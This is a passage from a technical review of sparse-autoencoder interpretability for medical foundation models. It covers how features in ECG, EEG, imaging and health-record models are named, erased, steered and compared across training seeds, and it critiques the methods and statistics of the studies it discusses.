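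The other common way to match features to concepts is through text. An early example in radiology is SAE-Rad, which Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues presented in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024). They trained an SAE on a chest X-ray encoder, automatically described each feature in text, and used the descriptions to compose radiology reports, so an inaccurate description could put a false finding into a patient's report.

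*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studies MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. The researchers gave GPT-4o examples that activated a feature and examples that didn't, and asked it to describe the feature. They gave it only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because they doubted that it could read the images reliably. A language model then used the description to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature.

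*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to MedCLIP, an encoder trained on chest X-rays and reports. The judge was MedGemma, a medical model that can take the X-rays themselves as input. Wesp and colleagues also used MedGemma. One copy described a feature from five of its top images, and another was asked to pick that description out of five candidates.

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, began with a list of medical terms instead. Their encoder, Merlin, converts both abdominal CT scans and text into lists of numbers, so they could give each feature the term whose numbers pointed in the most similar direction. For each patient, they took the terms belonging to the most active features and asked MedGemma to compare each term with the patient's radiology report. Each term received one of three verdicts:

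- **Aligned:** the report supports it.
- **Unaligned:** the report contradicts it or gives it no support.
- **Uncertain:** the report is too ambiguous to decide.

A patient's score for each verdict is the share of terms that received it, so the three scores add up to one.

| Study | What counted as a match | Judge | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | the right description ranks first of five | MedGemma | 17 of 100 features (DINOv3), 30 of 100 (BiomedParse) |
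| Bouzid and colleagues | the description predicts activation with an F1 score above 0.75 | a language model | 98% of 16,384 features |
| Renzulli and colleagues | the description identifies activating images with over 70% accuracy | MedGemma | all but 21 distinct descriptions, from a dictionary of 8,192 features |
| Haque and colleagues | the patient's report supports the term | MedGemma | about two thirds of a typical patient's top 25 terms; over nine tenths in a second dataset |

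The failure rates differ so much mainly because the tests differ. Wesp and colleagues tested only the 100 highest-scoring features, about 1% of the dictionary. The judge was given the same five images that the description came from, and the wrong options were descriptions of randomly chosen features. A judge can pass such a test just by telling "CT of the chest" from "MRI of the knee". In a separate demonstration, the researchers searched for an abdominal CT of an elderly patient by matching the query to feature descriptions. With BiomedParse's features, the search returned images of the chest.

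Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature, which is rare. They treat an F1 score of 0.5 as random performance, and 46% of the features fell below it. But a judge who always answers "active" gets half the answers right and misses no active examples, for an F1 score of 0.67. A description as vague as "a chest X-ray report" could therefore score above 0.5 without identifying anything. Seventeen features shared a description nearly this vague, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings." The highest-scoring descriptions were much more specific, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube, which scored 0.96.

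A low score in this study may also result from a flaw in the test. If a feature responds to something in the X-ray that the text doesn't mention, GPT-4o cannot describe it. The 46% failure rate therefore reflects both the features and the naming method.

MedSAE produced 21 descriptions and MedCLIP's own units produced only two, but MedSAE has 16 times as many features as MedCLIP has units. The descriptions correspond to 0.3% of the 8,192 features and 0.4% of the 512 units. This comparison is slightly unfair to the SAE, because the researchers removed duplicate descriptions and about 30% of its features were dead. Their accuracy plots, which adjust for the number of features, favour the SAE. The 21 descriptions cover fewer than 21 distinct findings, since nine mention oedema and five mention fluid around a lung, including "right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations" and the same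 effusion "with loculations".

Renzulli and colleagues also compared features with labels, without using descriptions. They correlated each feature with 14 chest X-ray labels and used entropy to measure how evenly the correlations were spread. The average was 2.25 bits for features and 2.38 for units, equivalent to equal correlations with 4.8 labels (2^2.25) and 5.2 labels (2^2.38), so the SAE made the features only slightly more specific. The measure doesn't account for how strong the correlations are. A feature with a correlation of 0.02 with one label and zero with the rest would get a perfect score.

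### When the report is the reference

Haque and colleagues found a median Aligned score of 0.30 to 0.35 on their first dataset and below 0.1 on the second. The scores barely changed when they varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that its scores are accurate.

Part of the failure comes from the naming step, which gives every feature the nearest term on the list even if no term fits. The reports also contribute, because radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings. For example, a feature that detects a small kidney cyst counts as Unaligned if the radiologist didn't mention the cyst. Haque and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that briefer reports explain the lower scores in the second dataset.

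Such omissions seem to be common. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched the abdominal CT scans, reports and laboratory results of 41,628 patients for early signs of disease. Nearly half of the imaging features they linked to later diagnoses weren't consistently documented in the accompanying reports. One of these features responded to severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel, as the researchers confirmed by looking at the scans. This feature would often appear wrong if it were checked against the reports.

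An Aligned score of 0.30 can also overstate agreement. Most abdominal reports mention the liver, so almost any of them may support a term such as "hepatic". Scoring each patient's terms against another patient's report would show how much agreement to expect by chance. Haque and colleagues don't report this control.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A feature's description can be fluent, medically sensible and accurate for the examples it was based on, but still be wrong about most of what activates the feature. This risk arises because the usual method shows the language model only the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

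Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 X-rays. A chest tube appears in all of the 1,000 that activate it most strongly, in 60% of the next 1,000, and in only 10% of the remaining 8,000. The rest of those 8,000 show pacemaker wires, ECG leads and other thin bright lines. A language model shown only the top 1,000 will name the feature "chest tube" rather than the more accurate "thin bright lines", although just 24% of the images that activate it show a chest tube.

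Whether a test detects the mistake depends on the examples it uses. Bouzid and colleagues wrote descriptions from the top tenth of activations and tested them on the top fifth. In this example, a judge who recognises every chest tube and makes no false positives would find 80% of the active images in the top fifth, for an F1 score of 0.89. If the test drew evenly on all active images, the same judge would find 24% of them, for a score of 0.39. The published F1 scores are therefore evidence only about strong activations. Duan and colleagues' equivalent test in CADENCE was better in this respect because it included weak and middling activations.

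If the inactive examples are random X-rays, few will contain a pacemaker wire, so the test can't show that the description confuses wires with tubes. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using harder inactive examples that resemble the active ones. They also found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too broad, at least among the strong activations.

Renzulli and colleagues warn that the names they obtain depend on which top images they show MedGemma, and they want medical experts to check the results. None of the four studies in the table reports that clinicians rated the descriptions. When one copy of a model writes the descriptions and another judges them, both can also make the same mistakes. If MedGemma mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung, the copy judging the description may well accept the error.

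### Tissue images

In *EXPOSE*, a pathology study, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for features associated with the scanner that produced an image. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on an encoder of prostate cancer tissue. They then fitted two linear classifiers, one to predict whether an image came from the ScanA or ScanB dataset and the other to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They matched a feature to the scanner or to relapse if it had a large weight in the corresponding classifier, then looked at the tissue that activated that feature most.

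The two datasets contain matched images of the same tissue samples, so differences between patients can't explain how the classifier tells the datasets apart. This makes the result easier to interpret than Zare's EEG comparison, where the datasets also came from different people. The features with the largest scanner weights often responded to the same tissue in both versions of an image, and some responded to the empty background.

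A large weight is weaker evidence of a match than a large correlation. In the two-unit example at the beginning, a probe for QRS duration gives unit B a large weight only because that unit cancels the height of the trace. A feature in EXPOSE could also have a large scanner weight because it cancels something irrelevant in another feature. Witte and colleagues present selected examples, but they don't include ratings from pathologists or report what share of features failed. They name expert evaluation as future work.

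In pathology, researchers can compare features with measurements because software can count cells. Le, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, found single features that correlate with the number of cells of one type, such as lymphocytes. Such a feature can be tested in the same way as one for QRS duration, without relying on a language model to judge it. The score still depends on how accurately the software counts the cells.

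### Laboratory values and vital signs

Patient records already contain the reference values. A sodium level of 128 mmol/L or a heart rate of 110 comes with a unit and a time, so researchers can compare it with a feature directly. But the model usually receives the same value as input. A feature for high sodium in the first layer may only repeat that input, and finding it reveals little about what the model has learned. Later layers are more informative because the model can combine or discard values there.

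*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* follows this change through FlatASCEND, a network that reads a patient's history as a list of events, such as drugs, diagnoses and laboratory results. It receives each laboratory result as one of five ranges, so "troponin, highest fifth" is a single event. The researchers could therefore find out what a feature responds to by counting events, without needing a language model to judge.

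In the first layer, 46% of the features responded to a single type of event, and the average feature responded to about three types. In the layer labelled 6, only 0.5% responded to a single type, and the average was 30. In that layer, 92% of the features drew most of their activation from one category of event, but a category such as "laboratory tests" is very broad, and only 4.4% of the features responded only to events in one category.

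One feature in this layer responded mainly to normal sodium. Another responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white cell count, and it predicted death better than any other single feature. High troponin accounted for only 30% of its activation, so the name "elevated troponin" would leave out most of what activates it. The five ranges also limit what these matches can show, because the network can't distinguish sodium levels of 139 and 141 if they fall in the same range. A feature for one range therefore reveals little about the exact value, just as a feature for "wide QRS" reveals little about the duration.

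The researchers then predicted deaths from the features, from the network's own units and from simple counts of each type of event. The table gives the AUROC.

| Patients and period observed | SAE features | Network's units | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Outpatients, one year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
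| Intensive care, MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

The last row shows the best result but is the least informative, because the full stay includes events such as an order for comfort care, which doctors give when they expect a patient to die. With only the first 48 hours of data, the features never beat the units, and in MIMIC-IV they did worse than counting events, so the SAE had lost information that the counts keep. The outpatient result points the same way but is based on only 41 deaths.

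Features did much worse at predicting length of stay, reaching an R² of 0.13 in the outpatient data, compared with 0.67 for the units. The researchers suggest that sparsity keeps large, distinct signals and discards the small activations that carry quantities, which fits the ECG results for single features. They argue against a simple loss of information because allowing more active features lowered the R² further, to −0.15. However, the negative R² may just mean that the regression on 3,072 features overfitted.

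Concept tests are also harder to interpret because doctors choose which measurements to order. They measure troponin when they suspect a heart attack, so a feature that responds only to the presence of a troponin result, whatever its value, would still correlate with heart disease. Holland and colleagues found a feature for slow conduction on the ECG that preceded heart failure, but they caution that it may reflect ECGs ordered because doctors already suspected a problem. To test fairly whether a feature represents a laboratory value, researchers would include only patients who had it measured and check whether the feature changes with the result.

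### Features that differ from the diagnosis codes

Hospitals also record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which provide ready-made yes-or-no concepts. But a model may organise illness differently. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on a model of MIMIC-IV records and used a language model to interpret the features. It concludes that the features form a system of clinical categories distinct from the ICD. Some single features were candidate matches for known syndromes (groups of signs that occur together).

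The researchers validated features by comparing them with held-out ICD-based diagnoses. This is a reasonable check for features that correspond to a code. For the more interesting features, those that differ from the ICD, a poor match could mean either that the feature is meaningless or that no ICD code describes it. Holland and colleagues also list problems with the ICD codes themselves: missing codes, wrong codes, late entries and differences between hospitals.

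Holland and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting features for what they predict instead of what they mean. They tested 4,285 features against 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan. A feature passed if it raised the odds of at least one diagnosis with a p-value below 0.05 divided by the 604,185 feature-diagnosis pairs tested, and 397 features (9%) did. The researchers interpreted the features separately.

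A clinician can check the names of the laboratory features in this group against numbers. One feature combines raised creatinine and urea with a low estimated filtration rate, the standard picture of impaired kidney function. But no single feature isolated the loss of protein in the urine, the other main measure used to grade chronic kidney disease, so protein loss would count as a miss on a concept list for kidney disease.

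Selecting features by how well they predict can also turn up one that nobody can name. One imaging feature was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses. It correlated with previous gallbladder removal and, more weakly, with signs of liver disease, but these didn't fully explain it. Holland and colleagues suggest it may be an unrecognised sign of general illness. A coverage test would miss this feature because it matches none of the concepts on the test's list.

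### Features that span hours

An SAE normally assigns features to one moment or one event, but a condition such as shock develops over hours and affects several measurements at once. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* introduces an SAE whose features have a duration. It works on data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, arranged in a grid of hours by about 135 variables.

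Each of its 1,280 features has a set of weights that specify which variables it covers, such as blood pressure and lactate. For each patient, a small network also places up to four time windows per feature. A window has a centre μ and a width σ, and its strength at hour t is

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

A window centred at hour 30 with a width of four hours has a strength of 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 34 and 0.01 at hour 42. A feature's activation is weighted by a window's strength, so researchers can see when a pattern occurred and which measurements it involved.

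Most features concentrate on one organ system, with a coherence of 91.9%, partly because the training rewards them for doing so. Without the time windows and the organisation by system, coherence fell to 36.9%, but the explanations identified the inputs behind a prediction about as well as before. The structure therefore makes the features easier to read without making the explanations noticeably more faithful to the model.

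A language model named the features based on the measurements of the patients whose data activated them most. Four clinicians rated 30 of these names, and their average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Most of the imaging studies lack this kind of direct human judgement, but the ratings cover only 2% of the dictionary.

The researchers also had a language model explain individual predictions, using either the named features or the input values that a standard attribution method marked as most important. A second language model rated the clinical reasoning in the feature-based explanations as better in 33 of 50 cases, with two ties, and the clinicians' votes also tended to favor them. When the researchers removed the feature names, the feature-based explanations no longer had a clear advantage. The researchers warn that a language model has enough medical information to write a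 fluent explanation from any source, so a good explanation may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

Because intensive-care data are numerical, the researchers could add a check that doesn't depend on wording. They used SOFA, a score that grades organ failure from measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine, to mark which values were clinically severe, and tested whether the features highlighted those values. Averaged over prediction tasks and datasets, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.61 for the five networks, not far above chance. It was 0.76 for one network that predicted deaths in one dataset. SOFA is a coarse standard, and a normal value can matter to a prediction, so a perfect score isn't the goal. But the agreement with measured severity is much weaker than the clinicians' ratings of the names would suggest.

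## Whether the model uses what it encodes

In one of the invented networks at the beginning, a probe could read the QRS duration perfectly although the network did not use it to compute the output. The same can easily happen with a foundation model, because the encoder learns its representation before anyone chooses a diagnosis to predict, and a classifier for one disease needs only part of that representation. Hu and colleagues point to a similar gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many visual areas of the brain, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.

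To test whether a model uses a measurement it encodes, researchers can erase every direction that predicts the measurement, or weaken or strengthen a single feature, and then check how the output changes. Unlike tests with concept activation vectors, these methods change the model's activations.

### Erasing a measurement from a layer

Erasure replaces the part of the activations that varies with a measurement by its average. Let h be one patient's activations, μ the average over the training patients, and u a direction of length one whose entries are proportional to each unit's covariance with the measurement. The edited activations are

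h′ = h − [u · (h − μ)] u

The rest of the network then runs on h′ with its weights unchanged. If a measurement consists of several numbers, such as an average and a maximum over the EEG channels, researchers remove several directions at right angles to each other.

In the two-unit layer from the beginning, unit A is the height of the trace plus the QRS duration, and unit B is the height minus the duration. Suppose the average height is 350 and the average duration 115, so μ = (465, 235), and that height and duration are unrelated. A rises with the duration as much as B falls, so u = (0.71, −0.71). For the patient with a height of 300 and a duration of 140, erasure gives

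h = (440, 160) → h′ = (415, 185)

Half the sum of the units is still 300, so the height is unchanged. Half the difference is now 115, the average duration. The network that predicted a block whenever A exceeded B by at least 240 now gets a difference of 230 instead of 280 and no longer predicts a block, which shows that it uses the duration.

The result is less clear if the measurements are correlated. Suppose heights have a standard deviation of 100, durations have a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.2. B then has no covariance with the duration, u becomes (1, 0), and erasure sets A to 465 for every patient. This would change the answers of a different network that uses only the height, which it computes as half the sum of A and B.

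LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits this damage. It accounts for the covariances among the units and removes the linear information about a measurement with the smallest possible change to the activations. In the correlated example, LEACE typically changes A by 40, while the simpler formula changes it by 106. LEACE would still affect the network that uses only the height, because it must remove the part of the height that can be predicted from the duration.

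### An audit of three EEG models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applies the simpler formula to CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM. Each model has 12 layers of 200 units, with frozen weights and a linear classifier trained for each task. The five tasks are detecting depression, mental stress and seizures, and classifying sleep stages and seizure types. The three models, five tasks and 63 hand-crafted EEG features give 945 combinations.

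The researchers first fitted a ridge regression for each feature at every layer and used validation data to choose the best layer. A feature counted as encoded if its R² at that layer was at least 0.04 and exceeded the R² for shuffled and random targets by 0.01. The R² also had to be at least 0.002 higher than in the second-best layer, so a feature that two layers encode equally well would fail. Under these rules, 847 combinations (89.6%) passed. An R² of 0.04 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.20, the pass mark in ECG-InterpBench. Many features scored far higher, and the median R² for the frequency features was between 0.7 and 0.85.

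For each of the 847 combinations, the researchers erased the feature at its best layer and measured how much the model's performance fell on test data. They used the AUROC for yes-or-no tasks and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, for the others. They counted a feature as used if the fall met three conditions:

- Its 95% interval was above zero.
- It remained significant after correction for testing 63 features.
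- It was larger than the fall after removing random directions.

The model used the feature in 648 of the 945 combinations (68.6%) and encoded it without using it in another 199 (21.1%). All three models used 50 of the 63 features in at least two tasks.

Features counted as "used" can affect a model's performance by very different amounts. CSBrain detects depression with an AUROC of 0.998, and erasing a frequency feature typically lowered that by 0.004. When CBraMod classified sleep stages, its macro-F1 was 0.779, and erasing a frequency feature typically lowered it by 0.304.

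The label "encoded only" is also uncertain, because a small effect can go undetected in a small test set. The mental-stress test set had 192 EEG segments. In this task, the researchers confirmed use of only six features for CSBrain, compared with 47 for CBraMod and 29 for LaBraM. CSBrain on mental stress accounts for 57 of the 297 cases in which they did not confirm use.

The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because the researchers resampled individual segments instead of patients, and segments from the same patient resemble each other.

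### Falls that overlap

Many of the 63 features contain nearly the same information. For example, the signal's variance, standard deviation and root-mean-square value are almost interchangeable when the signal averages zero. Erasing one largely erases the others, so all three can count as used even if the model depends on only one of them, or on something else that correlates with them.

The erasures overlap heavily. When CBraMod classified sleep stages, erasing any one of at least eight of the 16 frequency features lowered macro-F1 by about 0.3 or more. Those falls add up to over 2.4, three times the model's entire score. When the researchers compared families of features, they merged features with a correlation of at least 0.8, and the families' average effects barely changed. They did not merge correlated features when counting the 648.

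Some erasures may have disabled the classifier. When LaBraM classified seizure types, erasing any one of six features lowered macro-F1 by 0.529, the largest drop, to 0.171. With three equally common classes, a classifier that gives every recording the same label scores 0.167. The six features include gamma power and several measures of how much the signal fluctuates over time. It seems more likely that each erasure made the network give every recording the same label than that six different features were equally important.

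### Matching the size of the edit

The random control is meant to rule out such general damage. Most features consist of six numbers, so the eraser removes up to six of the layer's 200 directions, while the control always removes six. When the two differ, the control removes more directions than the eraser, which makes the test stricter.

A bigger concern is that the eraser can remove much more of a layer's variance than random directions do. Six random directions contain 3% of it on average, whereas the eraser chooses directions by covariance, which is larger where the layer varies more. Erasure might therefore cause a larger fall than removing random directions only because it makes a larger edit.

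The researchers ran two further controls that should be fairer, with erasers built from shuffled feature values or from random numbers. These erasers tend to remove more variation than random directions do, because chance covariances are also larger where the layer varies more. But a feature could count as used without beating either control or passing the researchers' check that a new probe could no longer read it after erasure.

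An experiment on the EEG signal itself indicates how much the size of an edit can matter. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed the alpha band, here 8 to 12 Hz, from recordings and measured how often each SAE feature was active before and after. For comparison, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. They tested two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and the image encoder DINOv3, which received each EEG as a picture. Testing each model on three datasets and at three depths gave 27 combinations.

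Removing the alpha band changed the features' activity 7.33 times as much as removing the comparison band. But EEG signals are stronger at lower frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the recordings themselves 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit in each recording by mixing it with the original signal. The share of the edit that they kept was

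λ = √(D_small / D_large)

D is the squared change to the signal divided by the signal's total energy. If removing alpha gives a D of 0.25 and removing the comparison band gives 0.01, λ is 0.2, so the alpha edit is scaled down to a fifth of its original size.

After matching, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 combinations had a ratio above 1. The average was 1.81 for REVE, 1.41 for CBraMod and 1.02 for DINOv3. The two EEG models still responded more to alpha, but most of the original difference was gone. Because there was only one comparison band, the remaining difference could also reflect a general sensitivity to low frequencies. The three test sets were small, with 2, 4 and 15 people.

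Cao and colleagues also checked whether features that responded strongly to alpha removal followed alpha power in unedited recordings. They had selected these features using edits of unmatched size. The average correlation was −0.07. The average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for control features that were active equally often. Most of these features should therefore not be called "alpha detectors" just because they responded to the edit.

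These ratios show why a control should match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions or the width of the band. The ratios themselves do not carry over to the EEG audit, which edited layers instead of signals and measured performance instead of feature activity.

### What the recovered performance shows

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* also tests whether the used features could replace the model. For each model and task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on those features alone and compared it with one trained on random numbers:

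share recovered = (score from features − score from noise) / (model's score − score from noise)

For CSBrain and sleep stages, the used features recovered 91.5% of the model's advantage over noise, calculated as (0.741 − 0.191)/(0.792 − 0.191). Across all models and tasks, they recovered 79.3%.

The table gives averages over the three models. The last two columns show the results of applying the same formula to the published scores for all 63 features and for the power in five frequency bands.

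| Task | Used features | All 63 features | Five band powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Seizure detection | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Seizure type | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mental stress | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Five band powers, chosen without any erasure, recover slightly more on average than the features that the erasures confirmed. The confirmed features recover clearly more only for sleep stages. The 79.3% is therefore poor evidence that the erasures identified what the models rely on.

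The percentages are so high because the baseline is noise. Random numbers contain no information about the patient, so all performance above guessing counts as recovered. Even perfect recovery would only show that simple features are enough for the task, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different evidence. An untrained copy of the encoder would be a harder and more informative baseline, as it was for linear probes.

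The researchers suggest that the unrecovered part on harder tasks may come from signal features nobody has named, or from nonlinear combinations of known ones. For seizure type, a simpler explanation is overfitting. The training set had 109 segments, while summarising the 63 features over channels produces 328 columns. The five band powers produce only 30 columns and did better for all three models.

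One robustness check is also hard to interpret. The researchers report that replacing the used features with the same number of randomly chosen features lowered the share recovered by 0.05 to 0.15 for every model and task. But LaBraM used all 63 features in seizure detection, so a random choice of 63 would be the same set. An appendix instead says the features were replaced with random numbers, which would make this check a repeat of the noise baseline.

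### Switching off one feature in an ECG model

In CADENCE, Duan and colleagues removed one SAE feature at a time. CSFM has no output for left bundle branch block, so they trained a linear predictor for it on the average of CSFM's last-layer activations. They found the feature that contributed most to the prediction and scaled it from its full value down to zero. They then converted the edited features back into activations and reran the predictor. They used 80 ECGs that the predictor had confidently classified as positive.

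Removing the feature lowered the logit (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death within a year. Removing a random feature of similar frequency and strength, or a feature for atrial fibrillation, did not change the logits.

Much of this result follows from the design. Every step after the edit is linear, so the fall in the logit is

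fall = average activation × (w · d)

Here, w holds the predictor's weights and d is the feature's direction. If the average activation is 0.5 and w · d is 1.24, removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.62 and halving it lowers the logit by 0.31. The steady decline that Duan and colleagues observed as they reduced the feature was therefore certain. They also chose the feature because it contributed most to the logit, which is almost the same as choosing it because removing it would lower the logit most. The atrial fibrillation feature could have no effect because they chose one at right angles to w. Only the random feature's effect was uncertain beforehand.

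The size of the fall is more informative. A fall of 0.62 multiplies the odds by 0.54, so a predicted probability of 0.95 would become 0.91. The predictor would still make the diagnosis, which suggests that it relies mostly on other features, even though a single feature can detect this diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.979.

The two controls remove other features and measure the same output. To show that a feature is selective, researchers also need to remove that feature and measure other outputs, because a feature whose removal lowered the logits for every conduction disorder would have passed this test.

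### Steering a readout and counting side effects

As mentioned earlier, ECG-InterpBench, by Duan and Qiu, tests for such side effects by comparing five SAE features with five of the last layer's own units. The test uses steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction instead of erasing information. To raise a fixed readout of a measurement, Duan and Qiu moved the five features or units towards their average values in patients with a high measurement.

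To keep the comparison fair, Duan and Qiu required features and units to raise the readout by the same amount, at most 0.25 standard deviations. They also limited the search to 768 of the 6,144 features, because the layer has only 768 units, and repeated the search with 20 different subsets. They set the strength of each edit on validation patients before scoring it on test patients.

The table gives the typical change in the readouts for other families of measurement as a multiple of the intended change.

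| Encoder | Measurements that qualified, of 49 | Side effects, units | Side effects, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 5 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| CSFM | 11 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| ECG-JEPA | 15 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 10 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| ST-MEM | 10 | 1.68 | 0.74 |

Changing features had significantly smaller side effects than changing units in all five encoders. Still, even in ECG-JEPA the typical unintended change was more than two thirds as large as the intended one, and in HuBERT-ECG it was larger. Some unintended change is unavoidable because the measurements are correlated in patients, but changing features is still far from adjusting QRS duration alone.

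The comparison includes only measurements for which an edit raised the readout by at least 0.05 standard deviations on validation patients with all three SAE seeds. In the five encoders shown, 51 of 245 combinations of encoder and measurement (21%) met this threshold, and ECG-FM has no result. The advantage of features is therefore established only for the measurements that were easiest to steer. The number of qualifying measurements also differs between encoders, so the table does not rank them fairly.

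Researchers have also tested steering on EEG models. Duan and Qiu cite *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2026), in which Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of EEG transformers and evaluated both steering and the features' clinical meaning.

### From an intervention to a claim about the model

What an experiment supports depends on whose output the researchers measured.

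| Source | What changed | Output measured | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* | directions in one layer that predict a feature | performance of the encoder and its task classifier | this model depends on something in those directions, perhaps a correlate of the feature |
| Duan and colleagues | one SAE feature in the last layer | logit of a predictor the researchers added | the added predictor gives weight to the feature |
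| Duan and Qiu | five features or units in the last layer | estimates of other measurements | features can shift some estimates with fewer side effects |
| Cao and colleagues | a frequency band in the EEG | activity of SAE features | the features respond more to losing alpha than to one other edit of equal size |

Only the EEG audit tests a complete model on a clinical task. The CADENCE result would apply to a hospital's own classifier only if that classifier gave the feature a similar weight, which the hospital would have to check. The result also does not show whether CSFM's own layers use the feature, because the edit comes after the last layer.

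A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Likewise, an ECG network that normally uses the QRS duration could keep its accuracy after researchers erase it by using a notched R wave instead.

Disabling a component can also exaggerate how much a behavior depends on it. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts singing because it disturbs other circuits that depend on the region.

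Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what a component is supposed to do and predict the consequences before they intervene. If a feature represents QRS duration and a network applies the 120 ms criterion, a smaller reduction in the feature should reverse the diagnosis for a patient at 125 ms than for one at 160 ms. Lowering the feature should also leave the output for atrial fibrillation almost unchanged. A feature that only detects a notch would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

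## Whether the same features return with another seed or hospital

Suppose researchers find an SAE feature for QRS duration and show that removing it changes a diagnosis. They then retrain the SAE on the same activations with another seed, and no similar feature appears. Only the SAE's dictionary has changed, because the encoder is frozen, whereas the concept vectors that reversed direction between trainings came from retrained networks. The feature's name is then weak evidence about the encoder, because the feature may be a product of one SAE training run.

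### Pairing two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 5,904 in the next. Researchers therefore compare the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

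The table shows invented similarities between three features from one seed (A) and three from another (B).

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Starting with the highest value would pair A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.1 and an average of 0.7. Random pairings average 0.4, the mean of all nine values, so the score above random is 0.3.

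Other researchers count the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two of the three pairs meet that threshold, so the same two dictionaries could score 0.3 or 67%, depending on the measure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three such measures. The strictest counts a pair only if both the features' directions and the weights that activate them match.

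Subtracting the similarity of random pairings removes any similarity that all features share, but not the increase that comes from choosing the best pairing. If each dictionary had 256 random directions in a layer of 768 units, similarity would average about zero for random pairings and about 0.1 for the best pairing.

### Subspace overlap

Two dictionaries can contain the same information without having any feature in common. Suppose the first has a feature for the height of the trace, with direction (1, 0), and another for the QRS duration, with direction (0, 1). The second has features for height plus duration, (0.71, 0.71), and duration minus height, (−0.71, 0.71). Even when the features are matched as well as possible, each pair has a similarity of only 0.71, but both dictionaries span the same plane.

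A subspace contains every direction that researchers can build by adding multiples of a group of features. If u₁ to uᵣ are directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that span the first subspace, and v₁ to vᵣ do the same for the second, a common measure of overlap is

overlap = (1/r) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. In the example, each of the four squared products is 0.5, so they sum to 2 and the overlap is 2/2 = 1.

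### How often features recur in clinical models

In ECG-InterpBench, Duan compared up to 256 of the most active features from each of the three seeds. The table gives the results on MIMIC-IV-ECG, averaged over widths and layers.

| Encoder | Similarity of matched features | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| ST-MEM | 0.348 | 0.760 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.340 | 0.748 |
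| HuBERT-ECG | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| CSFM | 0.293 | 0.778 |

Duan concludes that the subspace is the more stable unit for interpretation, but the two columns have different chance levels. Duan doesn't give the overlap formula, but under the one above, two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional layer would overlap by a third. The chance level is higher if the layer's activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions. If both subspaces were random within the same 350 dimensions, they would overlap by 256/350, or 0.73, which is about what Duan found.

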